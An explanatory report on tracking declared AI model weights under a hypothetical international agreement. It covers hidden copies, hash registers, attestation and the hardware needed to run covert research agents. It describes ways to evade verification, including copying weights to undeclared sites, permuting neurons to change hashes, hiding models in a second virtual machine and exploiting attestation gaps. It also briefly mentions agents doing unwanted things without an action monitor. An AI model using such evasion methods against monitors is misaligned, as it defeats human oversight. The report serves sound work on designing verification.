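# Accounting for declared AI model weights to keep them off unattested hardware

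## Why track a model's weights if its training is already logged?

Weight accounting is a proposed way to check that states or companies comply with an agreement limiting AI research. A trained AI model consists of weights, which are numbers learned in training and stored in a file, and the code that runs them. A developer or state (the inspected party) would report the models it has, and another state or body (the verifier) would try to establish where each file is stored and which machines load it. The idea is part of a wider literature on verifying AI agreements, most of which concerns chips and training runs. No agreement in force requires weight accounting, and its components are either proposals or products that companies built for other purposes.

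A training log doesn't cover later use of the model on undeclared hardware. Suppose two states agree to restrict automated AI research, and each lets the other log everything that runs in its declared data centres. A developer legally trains a model in one of them, the log records the run in full, and the verifier confirms that the record is accurate. Then someone copies the weights to drives, takes them to an undeclared building, and loads them onto machines there. The model now works as a research agent, running in a loop with tools for reading papers, writing code and launching experiments. The agreement forbids this, but the training log is still accurate, because the violation consists of inference (running a trained model to produce outputs) on chips the log never covered.

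Better logs would not show whether the weights are also being used on unattested hardware in another building. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a demanding way to check the work an operator declares. Thousands of times a day, the verifier picks one of the data centre's declared outputs, and the operator sends the input and the weights to a sealed computer on site, which helps to confirm that the calculation was what the operator claimed. Even if this worked perfectly, it would show only that the declared outputs are genuine.

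*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checks on declared uses of computing power from checks that there are no undeclared uses, which it divides into unexplained activity in known data centres and activity in hidden ones. The copied model falls into the last category, but the study covers only the use of "thousands of AI chips for multiple months", and a finished model can run on far less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to prove that no undeclared workload ran on a given cluster, but it does not cover undeclared machines. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten methods for detecting two kinds of violation, unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres. The training in the case above was authorised, which leaves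 only the data centre to detect.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers secret data centres the hardest part of the problem. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research organisation that favours halting superintelligence development. His paper also contains the simplest argument for tracking weights, which is that automating banned research in secret requires both unmonitored chips and the weights of a sufficiently capable model. A verifier that cannot be sure of finding every chip can try to keep such weights off the hidden ones.

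Covert AI projects also used to need human researchers, who are hard to hide. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development, few enough for a verifier to interview many of them and notice when some change jobs or disappear. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best means of finding covert projects. But AI systems are, in his words, "trivially copyable", and a project that uses copies of a model for most of its work has fewer people who might talk.

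### Where the politics stands

The agreement in this example is hypothetical. Scher bases it on a draft treaty that he and colleagues wrote in 2025. Governments have so far agreed only to talk, and an agreement that let one power inspect the other's model files would go far beyond that. The summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026 ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and China's foreign ministry confirmed the talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). Experts interviewed by VOA thought a mechanism for notifying incidents was possible but did not expect the talks to reach comprehensive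 governance (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains that understanding, and that Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). A further meeting is due at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

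### Hashes, sealed chips and signed reports

The technical proposals use hashes, a standard tool in computer security. A hash is a short fingerprint that a public algorithm computes from a file. SHA-256, a common algorithm, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file produces a quite different fingerprint, and nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the file, so a developer can give a rival the hash of a secret model without revealing the model. The hash commits the developer to a particular file, and an inspector who later gets access to a file can check whether it is the same one. The hash does not show how many other copies exist.

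A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a chip that isolates a program and its data from whoever operates the machine, including administrators. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account of the institute's verification work, cites Nvidia's Confidential Computing and Apple's Secure Enclave as existing examples.

Remote attestation lets a distant verifier check what software such a chip has loaded. In a typical design, the manufacturer places a private key inside the chip. The verifier sends a fresh random number, which prevents the operator from replaying an old report. The chip hashes its loaded software, uses its key to sign the hash and random number together, and sends back the result. The verifier then checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and the hash against a list of approved software. If both checks pass, the verifier knows what hardware is running what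 software, provided the key has never left the chip.

Much depends on that proviso. Discussing chips that would report their own location, MIRI warns that manufacturers did not design current chip security to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a chip's signing key, which would let the attacker sign any report.

Attested hardware here means chips whose reports the verifier checks under the agreement. All other chips are unattested, whether their owner has hidden them or they cannot produce such reports.

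### Two conditions for overseeing a model

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sets two conditions for verifying anything about how parties use a model. The verifier must know of every running copy, and every known copy must have the intended oversight.

Oversight of a ban on automated research might use a classifier, a second, much smaller model that reads the first model's inputs and outputs and flags forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart think this could cost less than a tenth of what the inference itself costs. They also think the classifier could miss many forbidden queries and still be useful, because a serious violation takes many queries and confirming even one would be a grave finding. If a classifier catches each forbidden query with probability p, the chance of catching at least one in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p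 at one in a thousand and 10,000 queries, that chance is more than 99.99%. The formula assumes that each query is an independent draw, but a user who finds a disguise that works will keep using it, and Scher lists such disguises among the difficulties of monitoring inference.

Nothing comparable makes up for omissions under the first condition. Even if a verifier knows of 999 copies out of 1,000, whoever holds the missing copy can make a thousand more from it and use it to answer as many queries as their machines allow, with no classifier attached. The first condition therefore barely tolerates one omission, although the second can be met with an instrument that misses some cases. Weight accounting is an attempt to meet the first condition.

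Scher and Thiergart propose three main routes to it and a fourth that they call speculative. They rate each as medium in feasibility and estimate how long development would take.

| Route to knowing every running copy | Estimated development time | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Confine the weights to the data centre that trained them, or to a few others | 1–5 years | Security that holds against insiders, including the host country's own |
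| Encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them | 2–4 years | Chips that keep their private keys even under physical attack |
| Restrict what most of the world's AI chips may run | 2–6 years | An authority that covers nearly all relevant chips |
| Keep one small, indispensable part of the computation in a monitored data centre (speculative) | 1–5 years | A part that nobody can reproduce elsewhere |

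The encryption estimate comes from Scher and Thiergart's full table of mechanisms. All four estimates date from November 2024, so the optimistic end of every range had passed by the end of November 2026. Little follows from that alone, since these are rough guesses at research time and the research depends on funding. In June 2026, Scher still placed checks on what chips are doing among the mechanisms that need significant research first.

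Of the four, Scher and Thiergart find confinement the most promising. They expect the restrictions on chips to build some confidence but not to give strong guarantees, because no authority is likely to cover every chip. The speculative route is weak when the suspect is the developer who trained the whole model, because that developer once had the indispensable part too and could have kept it.

### When the owner is the suspect

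MIRI says that monitoring every copy of a model may be doable if developers can secure the weights "from theft" in a small number of data centres. Theft is the usual worry, and AI companies have their own reasons to guard against it. The attacker is an outsider or a disloyal employee, so the owner and those guarding the weights are on the same side. The owner holds the keys, reads the alarms and wants to hear about a leak at once.

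Under an agreement, the inspected party owns the model, and may well own the building and the chips and employ everyone who works there. It may also want a copy to get out. Scher and Thiergart's version of confinement has to withstand "subversion by the AI developer" and insiders acting for the country that operates the site.

Much of ordinary security stops working when the owner is the suspected attacker. An alarm in the owner's control room alerts the attacker, and the owner could falsify any access records it keeps. Designers of secure chips often rely on locked doors to keep attackers away from the hardware, but here the attacker has the key and can take a chip to a laboratory for as long as it likes. Securing the weights now also does nothing about copies the owner made earlier, while the weights were unencrypted.

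The nearest commercial comparison is digital rights management, which tries to stop customers from copying films and music. The customer's own device has to decrypt a film to show it, so the protection is in the hands of the person it is meant to restrain. Scher names it as the closest precedent for chips that run only approved models, and concedes that its record is poor. Weight accounting is in a worse position in one respect, because the party under suspicion holds the original weights, whereas a film studio wants its copy protection to work.

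Ordinary theft also remains a risk. The verifier may be a rival state that wants the model for itself, so Baker and colleagues require any scheme they consider to protect confidentiality. Inspectors have to learn enough to check that the owner is keeping to its declaration without learning the weights. Third parties might steal the weights too. Scher doubts that corporate security would withstand a well-resourced state, so a hidden copy could come from a developer that had followed every rule. A verifier who found such a copy would have to work out whether the developer had been robbed or had allowed the theft.

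### Why the books balance anyway

Accounting for model weights differs from accounting for fissile material under nuclear safeguards, because weights can be copied without reducing what the original site holds. Removing plutonium from a plant leaves less of it there, so an inspector can look for losses by taking what the plant held at the start of a period, adding what came in, subtracting what went out, and comparing the result with what is there at the end. If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 35, it should have 105. If the inspectors find 97, somebody has to explain where the other 8 kilograms went. In practice the two figures never match exactly, because measurements have errors, and those errors can mask a small diversion.

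Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counts the declared copies before and after someone makes an undeclared one will find the same number, with the same hashes. More accurate measurement would not reveal a discrepancy.

Chips are closer to plutonium because each one can be in only one place at a time. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards, partly because so few firms make them. Chip time can also be added up. In what they call compute accounting, an operator compares the total work it has declared and had checked with what its chips could have done, to show that too little capacity is left over for a violation. This comparison can be inaccurate. For example, chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so an operator may declare a training run of 10^25 arithmetic operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The accounting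 also covers only the chips that the verifier knows about.

There is no such total for weights, only events that an inspector might catch. The file has to cross a network link or be carried out the door to reach the hidden building, and a machine has to load it before the model can run.

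## What could a party do with a hidden copy of the weights?

The amount of hardware the undeclared building needs depends first on the size of the weights file. The leading AI companies do not publish the sizes of their models, so this example uses Mistral Large 4, which the French developer Mistral AI released in autumn 2026 for anyone to download. It can stand in for a secret model of similar size. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Only 52 billion are active at a time, because the model consists of many parts and uses a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). All the parts still have to be in memory, since the model may use any of them for the next token.

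### Fitting the model into memory

Developers can choose how precisely to store each parameter. At 8 bits, or one byte, 1.05 trillion parameters take up 1,050 gigabytes (GB). Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* reports a 4-bit file of about 610 GB, which fits on one portable drive. Storing every parameter at exactly 4 bits would take 525 GB, but 4-bit formats usually add scaling factors and keep some parts of a model at higher precision, which probably explains the other 85 GB.

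An Nvidia H100 has 80 GB of memory, according to the cloud company Spheron, so the 8-bit version would fit on 14 H100s and the 4-bit version on 8. Eight chips would have only 30 GB left over, though, and a running model needs working memory. As an agent reads and writes, the chips store intermediate results for every token in its context, the text the model is taking into account. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the context, and each agent needs its own.

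H100s usually come in servers of eight, so two servers are a sensible minimum. Their 16 chips have 1,280 GB of memory in total, which leaves 230 GB of working memory after loading the 8-bit weights, or 670 GB after loading the 4-bit weights.

Mistral's recommendations fit this arithmetic. Lautier reports that the company asks for four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 chips to run the 4-bit version. Four B200s have 768 GB of memory, 158 GB more than the file. For the previous model, with 675 billion parameters, Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* recommends one server of H100s for the 4-bit version and one server of H200s or B200s for the 8-bit version. The 8-bit weights take up about 675 GB, more than the 640 GB of memory on eight H100s.

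Lower precision has drawbacks. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3*, a guide from an open-source project for running models, notes that the 4-bit version of that model saves memory on H100s but runs no faster than the 8-bit one. Its performance also drops when the context exceeds 64,000 tokens, which is common for coding agents. Lautier describes even more compressed versions of Mistral Large 4 that take up 302 to 378 GB at 2 bits and 233 GB at 1 bit, small enough for a Mac Studio desktop computer with 512 GB of memory. Nobody has published measurements of how much ability those versions lose.

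### How many agents the chips can serve

A machine that can hold the model may still be too slow to be much use. The most relevant published speeds come from AA-AgentPerf, a hardware test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models and chips. The test replays recorded sessions of coding agents fixing problems in public software projects, and it adds agents until the chips can no longer maintain a set speed. *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* gives an average input of about 27,000 tokens per request and a typical pause of one second whenever an agent uses a tool.

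Nvidia has published results for a tier in which at least three quarters of requests must receive at least 30 tokens a second. An H200, essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, served 1.4 agents at once. A GB300, one of 72 connected chips in a rack, served 57.5.

Using the first figure for Mistral Large 4 on H100s takes three assumptions:

- An H100 serves as many agents as an H200. This is probably too generous, because its memory is slower.
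- Mistral Large 4 is as demanding as the model in the test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This is probably too strict, because the chip research firm SemiAnalysis puts that model at 1.6 trillion parameters.
- The software was well tuned. Nvidia set up the GB300 test, but Artificial Analysis set up the H200 test itself, and Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) warns that the H200 may have more room for improvement.

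The H100's smaller memory need not be an obstacle. If the H200 test used a standard server of eight 141 GB chips, it had 1,128 GB of memory. DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes up at least 800 GB at 4 bits, which leaves at most 328 GB for 11 agents, or about 29 GB each. Sixteen H100s holding the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 have 670 GB left for 22 agents, or about 30 GB each.

On these assumptions, the two servers in the hidden building run about 22 agents (16 × 1.4). The agents run around the clock, so together they work as many hours a week as 92 people with 40-hour jobs, although an hour of an agent's work may be worth more or less than an hour of a person's.

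Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic, a leading AI company that develops the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. Anthropic's models may be larger or smaller than Mistral's. If they were the same size, running 30,000 agents would take about 21,400 H100s (30,000 ÷ 1.4) or about 520 GB300s (30,000 ÷ 57.5). The GB300s would fill a little over seven racks. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption changes at a time. The factors of two and ten are illustrative, not measured.

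| Assumption | Agents per chip | Chips for 30,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| H100s serve as many agents as H200s did in the test | 1.4 | 21,400 |
| H100s serve half as many | 0.7 | 42,900 |
| Better software doubles the H200 result, and H100s match it | 2.8 | 10,700 |
| H100s match the H200 result, but agents use the model a tenth as much as in the test | 14 | 2,140 |
| GB300s, as in the test | 57.5 | 520 |
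| GB300s, and agents use the model a tenth as much as in the test | 575 | 52 |

The reduced use in two of these rows is realistic for some research. A coding agent in the test waits about a second for its tools, but an agent that has started a training experiment may wait hours for the result. Other agents can use the chips during that time. Longer contexts reduce the number of agents the chips can serve, because each agent takes up more memory.

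Chip type matters more than any other factor in the table. A GB300 served 41 times as many agents as an H200, far more than the difference in their arithmetic speed, though better tuning accounts for an unknown part of the gap. The same number of H100-equivalents can therefore support very different numbers of agents, which is a problem for any agreement that sets its thresholds in that unit.

Newer chips also make the site less conspicuous because they need less power for the same work. By Nvidia's figures, each megawatt supplied to the chips supports 2,600 agents on H200s and 61,400 on GB300s. An Anthropic-sized workforce of 30,000 agents would draw about 11.5 megawatts on the older chips and half a megawatt on the newer ones, not counting cooling and other equipment. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in October 2026 that Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, handled up to 5.7 times as many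 tokens per megawatt as the GB300. If the number of agents rose in proportion, the same workforce would need less than a tenth of a megawatt.

### The comparison with training

Mistral says it trained Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to Gerke's *Large 4*. *Fransız yapay zekâ devi sınırları zorluyor*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, gives 4,000 chips and a training period of two months. Using the lower chip count and 60 days, we get 228,000 chip-days of training.

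Four B200s can run the finished model, which was trained on about a thousand times as many chips of the same generation. At the same efficiency, four chips would need 156 years to repeat the training, even if they had enough memory to attempt it. The 520 chips that could serve 30,000 agents would need more than 14 months. A verifier might be confident of noticing a secret training run on thousands of chips and still miss a building that holds a few dozen.

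The contrast is weaker on older hardware. Mistral trained its previous large model on 3,000 H200s. At the rate in the agent test, 30,000 agents would need seven times as many. Inference takes few chips when a party wants one copy and a small team of agents, but a workforce as large as Anthropic's can take more chips than training did. A covert project limited to smuggled older chips would be much easier to find than one with the latest racks.

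A party that already had a hidden training cluster could use it for inference. If Mistral's 3,800 chips were GB300s, they could serve about 218,000 agents. SemiAnalysis found that the GB300 had up to 2.83 times the throughput of the GB200, an earlier Grace Blackwell chip, so 3,800 GB200s might serve closer to 77,000. These ratios are unknown for the leading closed models because their developers don't publish the models' sizes or how many chips they were trained on.

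### How much research can agents do by themselves?

The number of agents matters only if they can do useful research. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from level 0, where AI is not involved, to level 5, where it works without any human in the loop. At level 3 AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

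Mint reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. The index is based on Anthropic's own records, such as staff Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. The rise since February is large enough that moderate errors would not erase it, but the 26% figure could be quite inaccurate.

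Agents are much better at carrying out experiments than at choosing them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. Claude can match or outperform skilled people when given a well-specified experiment, but Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

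Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe a more impressive result in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Anthropic's models spent five to seven days proposing and testing ideas on an open problem in AI safety. They improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time managed 23%. The models were given the problem and a score to improve, so the project did not test whether they could choose a worthwhile goal.

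A covert project in late 2026 would therefore still need people who know which experiments are worth running and can tell when a result is wrong, though fewer than before. That supports Scher's argument that automation leaves fewer potential whistleblowers, but automation doesn't yet eliminate them. A model's owner is well placed to supply these people, since it can quietly assign a few of the researchers who built the model.

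The project would also have to monitor its own agents. Mint reports that an automated monitor at Anthropic checks every action before an agent carries it out, and that in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Agents made more than a billion decisions that month, so the monitor blocked over 21,000. A hidden site could copy the monitor along with the model, or run without it and accept that some agents would do things nobody wanted.

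### Labour and computing power

AI research needs labour to devise experiments, write code and interpret results, and computing power to run the experiments. A stolen or hidden copy of the weights provides a great deal of labour, but the party holding it must get the computing power elsewhere. The danger it poses depends partly on how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, shows why the shortage might matter. If agents speed up a share *s* of the research process by a factor *k* and leave the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*). For example, if waiting for experiments takes half the time and agents do everything else ten times faster, research as a whole becomes 1.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents could at most double its speed.

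In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Claude was already writing most of the code the company adopted at the time. If that judgement is right, the research still takes more than half as long as it did before. A shortage of chips may be one reason. A shortage of people to review code may be another, since The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review had become the new bottleneck at the company. A covert project willing to skip that review might move faster, but with more mistakes.

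Fist and colleagues say that a shortage of computing power and diminishing returns to research effort might mean even full automation only keeps progress at its current pace. The measurements they cite conflict on whether partial automation has already sped up progress. In Anthropic's own tests, its recent Mythos models were on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

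A good counterargument is that labour can partly replace computing power. Better researchers waste fewer experiments, and better code gets more out of the same chips. Fist and colleagues report that Anthropic's models now significantly outperform people, given the same amount of time, on a task of speeding up AI training. An agent that halves the computing power an experiment needs in effect doubles the number of chips available for it. Nobody has measured how far this could go with the small, fixed supply of chips a hidden site would have.

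The shortage would be much worse at a covert site than at Anthropic, because agents and experiments would compete for the same few chips. On a site with 1,000 GB300s, 30,000 agents would occupy about 520 chips and leave 480 for experiments, or one for every 62 agents. Running 3,000 agents would occupy about 52 chips and leave 948, or nearly one for every three agents. Most of the 30,000 agents would probably spend their time waiting. A sensible covert project would therefore run far fewer agents than its chips could serve, so the number of agents that fit on a site is a poor measure of the research it can produce.

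The 16 H100s in the smaller example have no spare capacity for experiments while all 22 agents are working. Those agents could still read papers, write and check code, and plan experiments, which the party's own staff could run in a declared data centre. The log there would record each experiment correctly, but not that a hidden agent had designed it. Anyone relying on such logs to enforce a ban on automated research would miss the automated part, and the party could use all its declared chips for whatever experiments the agreement allowed.

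### Reinforcement learning

Inference and training overlap in reinforcement learning, a method developers use to improve a model after its initial training. The model attempts many tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, and another program or model scores each attempt. The chips then calculate how to adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely, and the adjusted model starts on the next batch of tasks.

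The attempts are ordinary inference, and so is the scoring when a model does it. A large fraction of the computing in reinforcement learning is therefore inference, as the online post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out. An attempt can run to hundreds of steps, and the model has to generate its text one token at a time, whereas the chips can process the finished text all at once to calculate the adjustment.

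Mistral released a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and then spent three weeks on reinforcement learning. Lautier reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of completing tasks by typing commands into a computer, rose from 28% to 41%. A party with a hidden copy of the finished model could use all its chips for more reinforcement learning, without repeating the two months of training that came before.

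Adjusting the weights takes more memory than running the model. A common rule of thumb for full training is 16 bytes per parameter, which covers the weights, the planned changes to them and running averages of past changes. For 1.05 trillion parameters this comes to 16,800 GB, the memory of 210 H100s, before counting working memory. The two-server site could not fully train the model, but it could train a small add-on to it, which takes far less memory. A site with 520 GB300s, at 288 GB each, would have almost nine times the 16,800 GB.

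The overlap also makes it harder to supervise declared chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests limiting the connections between groups of chips, so that the groups can exchange enough data for text inference but not enough for a large training run. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that such limits probably would not slow reinforcement learning much, because it needs less communication than other training. Even if an inspector establishes that chips are running inference, the chips could still be doing most of the work of a training run.

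Once chips at the hidden site adjust the model's weights, it is no longer an exact copy, and its file has a different hash from the one the party declared.

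## What can a register of weight hashes prove?

A weight register is a list of hashes that commit developers to the models they have declared. A verifier could use it to confirm that the model running in a data centre today is the one inspectors tested last month, without learning its weights. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, suggests that developers commit every checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during or after training) to at least one independent body. They would also commit the training data used between checkpoints and the software that surrounds the finished model. Under this proposal, nobody could run a model without approval, even inside the company that made it, so the rule would cover research agents.

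### From a file to a root

The developer and the verifier must first agree on exactly what to hash. Weights come in tensors, which are grids of numbers, and a large model can have thousands of them. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) explains that the popular safetensors format begins each file with a list of the tensors' names, shapes, number formats and positions. The program that converts Llama-type models to GGUF, another popular format, rearranges the rows of some tensors. A model's safetensors and GGUF files therefore have different hashes even if they contain the same numbers.

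Registration could work like this:

1. The developer puts the weights into an agreed standard form, for example with the tensors in alphabetical order, the numbers in each tensor row by row, and every number at the precision the chips will use.
2. It hashes each tensor together with its name, shape and number format.
3. It combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one hash is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root.
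4. It sends the root to the verifier, who adds the date, signs both and returns a copy as a receipt.

If a model has only four tensors, A, B, C and D, the developer computes their hashes, a, b, c and d. It hashes a and b together to get ab, c and d together to get cd, and finally ab and cd together to get the root. With SHA-256, the root is 32 bytes long.

Months later, an auditor wants to check C. The developer provides C and the hashes d and ab. The auditor hashes C to get c, combines it with d to get cd, combines ab with cd, and compares the result with the registered root. If they match, C is the tensor the developer registered, because nobody knows how to find a different one with the same SHA-256 hash. The auditor does not see A, B or D, but could identify a very simple tensor, such as a row of ones, by guessing it and hashing the guess. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret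 random number to each tensor before hashing it.

Each doubling of the number of tensors adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for one tensor in a model with 4,096 tensors needs 12 hashes, or 384 bytes. A developer that doesn't want to reveal a whole tensor could divide the weights into smaller blocks. At 8 bits per weight, Mistral Large 4 would make about a million blocks of one megabyte each, and the proof for one block would still be less than a kilobyte.

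Spot checks on blocks are good at catching a substituted model, because full fine-tuning changes nearly every block, but they often miss small edits. If someone changes one block in a million, 1,000 random checks have a 0.1% chance of finding it, so the verifier has to hash the whole file to catch such edits reliably. This doesn't take long. A modern processor core computes SHA-256 at roughly one to two gigabytes a second, so it would need 9 to 18 minutes for the 1,050 GB of Mistral Large 4, and many cores can share the work.

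The receipt proves that the developer had the file by a certain date, but not that the file is the model the developer claims. A developer could register a weaker model, or random numbers, and keep its best model off the list. Someone therefore has to load the registered file, test it and connect it to a logged training run.

### What a verifier can do with the root

Companies already hash and sign model files for commercial reasons. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released a tool that hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes and signs the list. Anyone who downloads the model can then tell whether a third party has altered it. The signature doesn't show whether the developer has other, unsigned models.

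Under an agreement, a register's most basic use would be to confirm that developers deploy the model they submitted for testing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests running the model in a TEE during both evaluation and deployment to show that the code and weights are the same. The verifier could then compare the hash in each attestation report with the root listed in the register. This comparison is reliable only if the chip's signing key is secure.

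A register can also connect outputs to models. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes a log in which an operator declares that a server ran model M on data X at a certain time and produced output Y, with hashes replacing anything secret. When an auditor picks an entry to re-run with the registered weights, the operator first proves that the entry belongs to the log it committed to earlier, with the same kind of Merkle proof as above.

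Attested chips could also refuse to load unlisted models, or a server could withhold the key to encrypted weights until it has checked their hash. The attestation report then has to cover everything that affects how the model runs, including settings and configuration files. Gloria Z thinks such a system is perhaps most likely to fail through gaps in this coverage, because an operator can exploit them without breaking any cryptography.

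Even a complete report covers only one virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others. The operator could run an unlisted model in a second one, and the first machine's report would still be accurate. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. An operator who hid 1% of that capacity could use it to perform 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 100 days.

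### Working models with no listed hash

Because any change to a file changes its hash, a register can't recognise a model that its owner has quantised, fine-tuned or otherwise altered.

The owner can even change the hash without changing what the model does. In part of each layer, one tensor produces a set of intermediate values, called neurons, and the next tensor adds them up in different proportions. The owner can reorder the neurons by rearranging both tensors in the same way, and the sums stay the same, just as 2 + 3 equals 3 + 2. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, has 11,008 neurons in this part of each of its 32 layers. The number of ways to order one layer's neurons is almost 40,000 digits long. With some types of neuron, the owner can also double the weights going in and halve the weights coming out. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves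 Traces*, disguised small models in both ways and accepted only copies whose outputs changed by 0.0001 or less.

Gloria Z warns of the opposite failure, in which a badly specified scheme gives two very different models the same hash, even if the hash function is sound. Suppose a developer wants to keep its architecture secret, so the scheme hashes all the numbers in one long string and leaves out the tensors' shapes. Six numbers could then form two rows of three or three rows of two. A model would use these grids quite differently, but they would have the same hash.

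Checking the weights too early causes a similar problem. If a chip checks the full-precision file and then quantises it, nobody has checked the quantised weights against the register, and a dishonest quantising program could have changed them. Hashing the shapes, and the weights in the form the chips run, would prevent both errors.

### Permitted or forbidden?

A list of permitted models works much better than a list of forbidden ones, because changing one bit of a model's weights changes its hash. The owner of a forbidden model could make that change and run the model anyway, so a forbidden list would catch only people who copy a file without altering it, such as a careless thief. If chips run only the models on a permitted list, they will refuse a permitted model that has been altered by even one bit.

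*A system overview* describes checking a deployed system against a list of approved ones as unambiguous and deterministic. The difficult judgements are deciding which models to approve before the check and deciding afterwards whether an approved model's outputs are evidence of forbidden use.

The drawback is that every version needs its own entry. Mistral Large 4 already exists at several precisions, and each adjustment during reinforcement learning produces new weights. Adding a 32-byte root to a list is easy to automate, but testing and approving a model takes time. Developers would probably want quick approval for minor changes, such as quantising a model that has already passed. The verifier would then need a way to tell whether a new file is a minor variation on an approved one.

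### Recognising derived models

The most reliable method is to record each change as it happens. The developer registers the derived model's root with its parent's root, the program that made the change and a commitment to any training data. Quantising is quick and repeatable, so the verifier can rerun the program on the parent model inside a secure machine and check the result against the declared hash. Fine-tuning takes longer, but the verifier can rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of training between registered checkpoints.

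A record like this depends on the owner to keep it complete. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, list no parent model. Those developers had no duty to report one, so the figure is a poor guide to behaviour under a treaty, but it does show that many developers don't fill in such records unprompted.

If the owner has not recorded a change, a verifier with access to both weight files can test whether one model descends from the other. Models trained separately have unrelated weights because training starts from random numbers. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a descendant still resembles its parent.

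Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads 100 to 300 MB of the roughly 15 GB in a 7-billion-parameter model and compares the sample with a database of known models. In their benchmark, it identified the right parent for all 13 derived models and raised no false alarms among 107 unrelated pairs. By a common rule of thumb, if *n* independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The false alarm rate could therefore be almost 3%, and the rate of missed descendants above 20%. The pairs are also not fully independent, because the same models appear in many of them.

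The tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model, if it has a list of candidate parents. For a model whose published recipe combined three others in the proportions 36%, 34% and 30%, it estimated 37%, 35% and 29%. A verifier could use this to check a declared merge.

The tool wasn't designed for a determined opponent, though. Shuffling a model's neurons defeats three of its four measures, and Bin Adil and Aamir don't consider opponents who can retrain the model on a large scale. The tool also found no match for SOLAR, a model whose developers had expanded Mistral 7B from 32 layers to 48.

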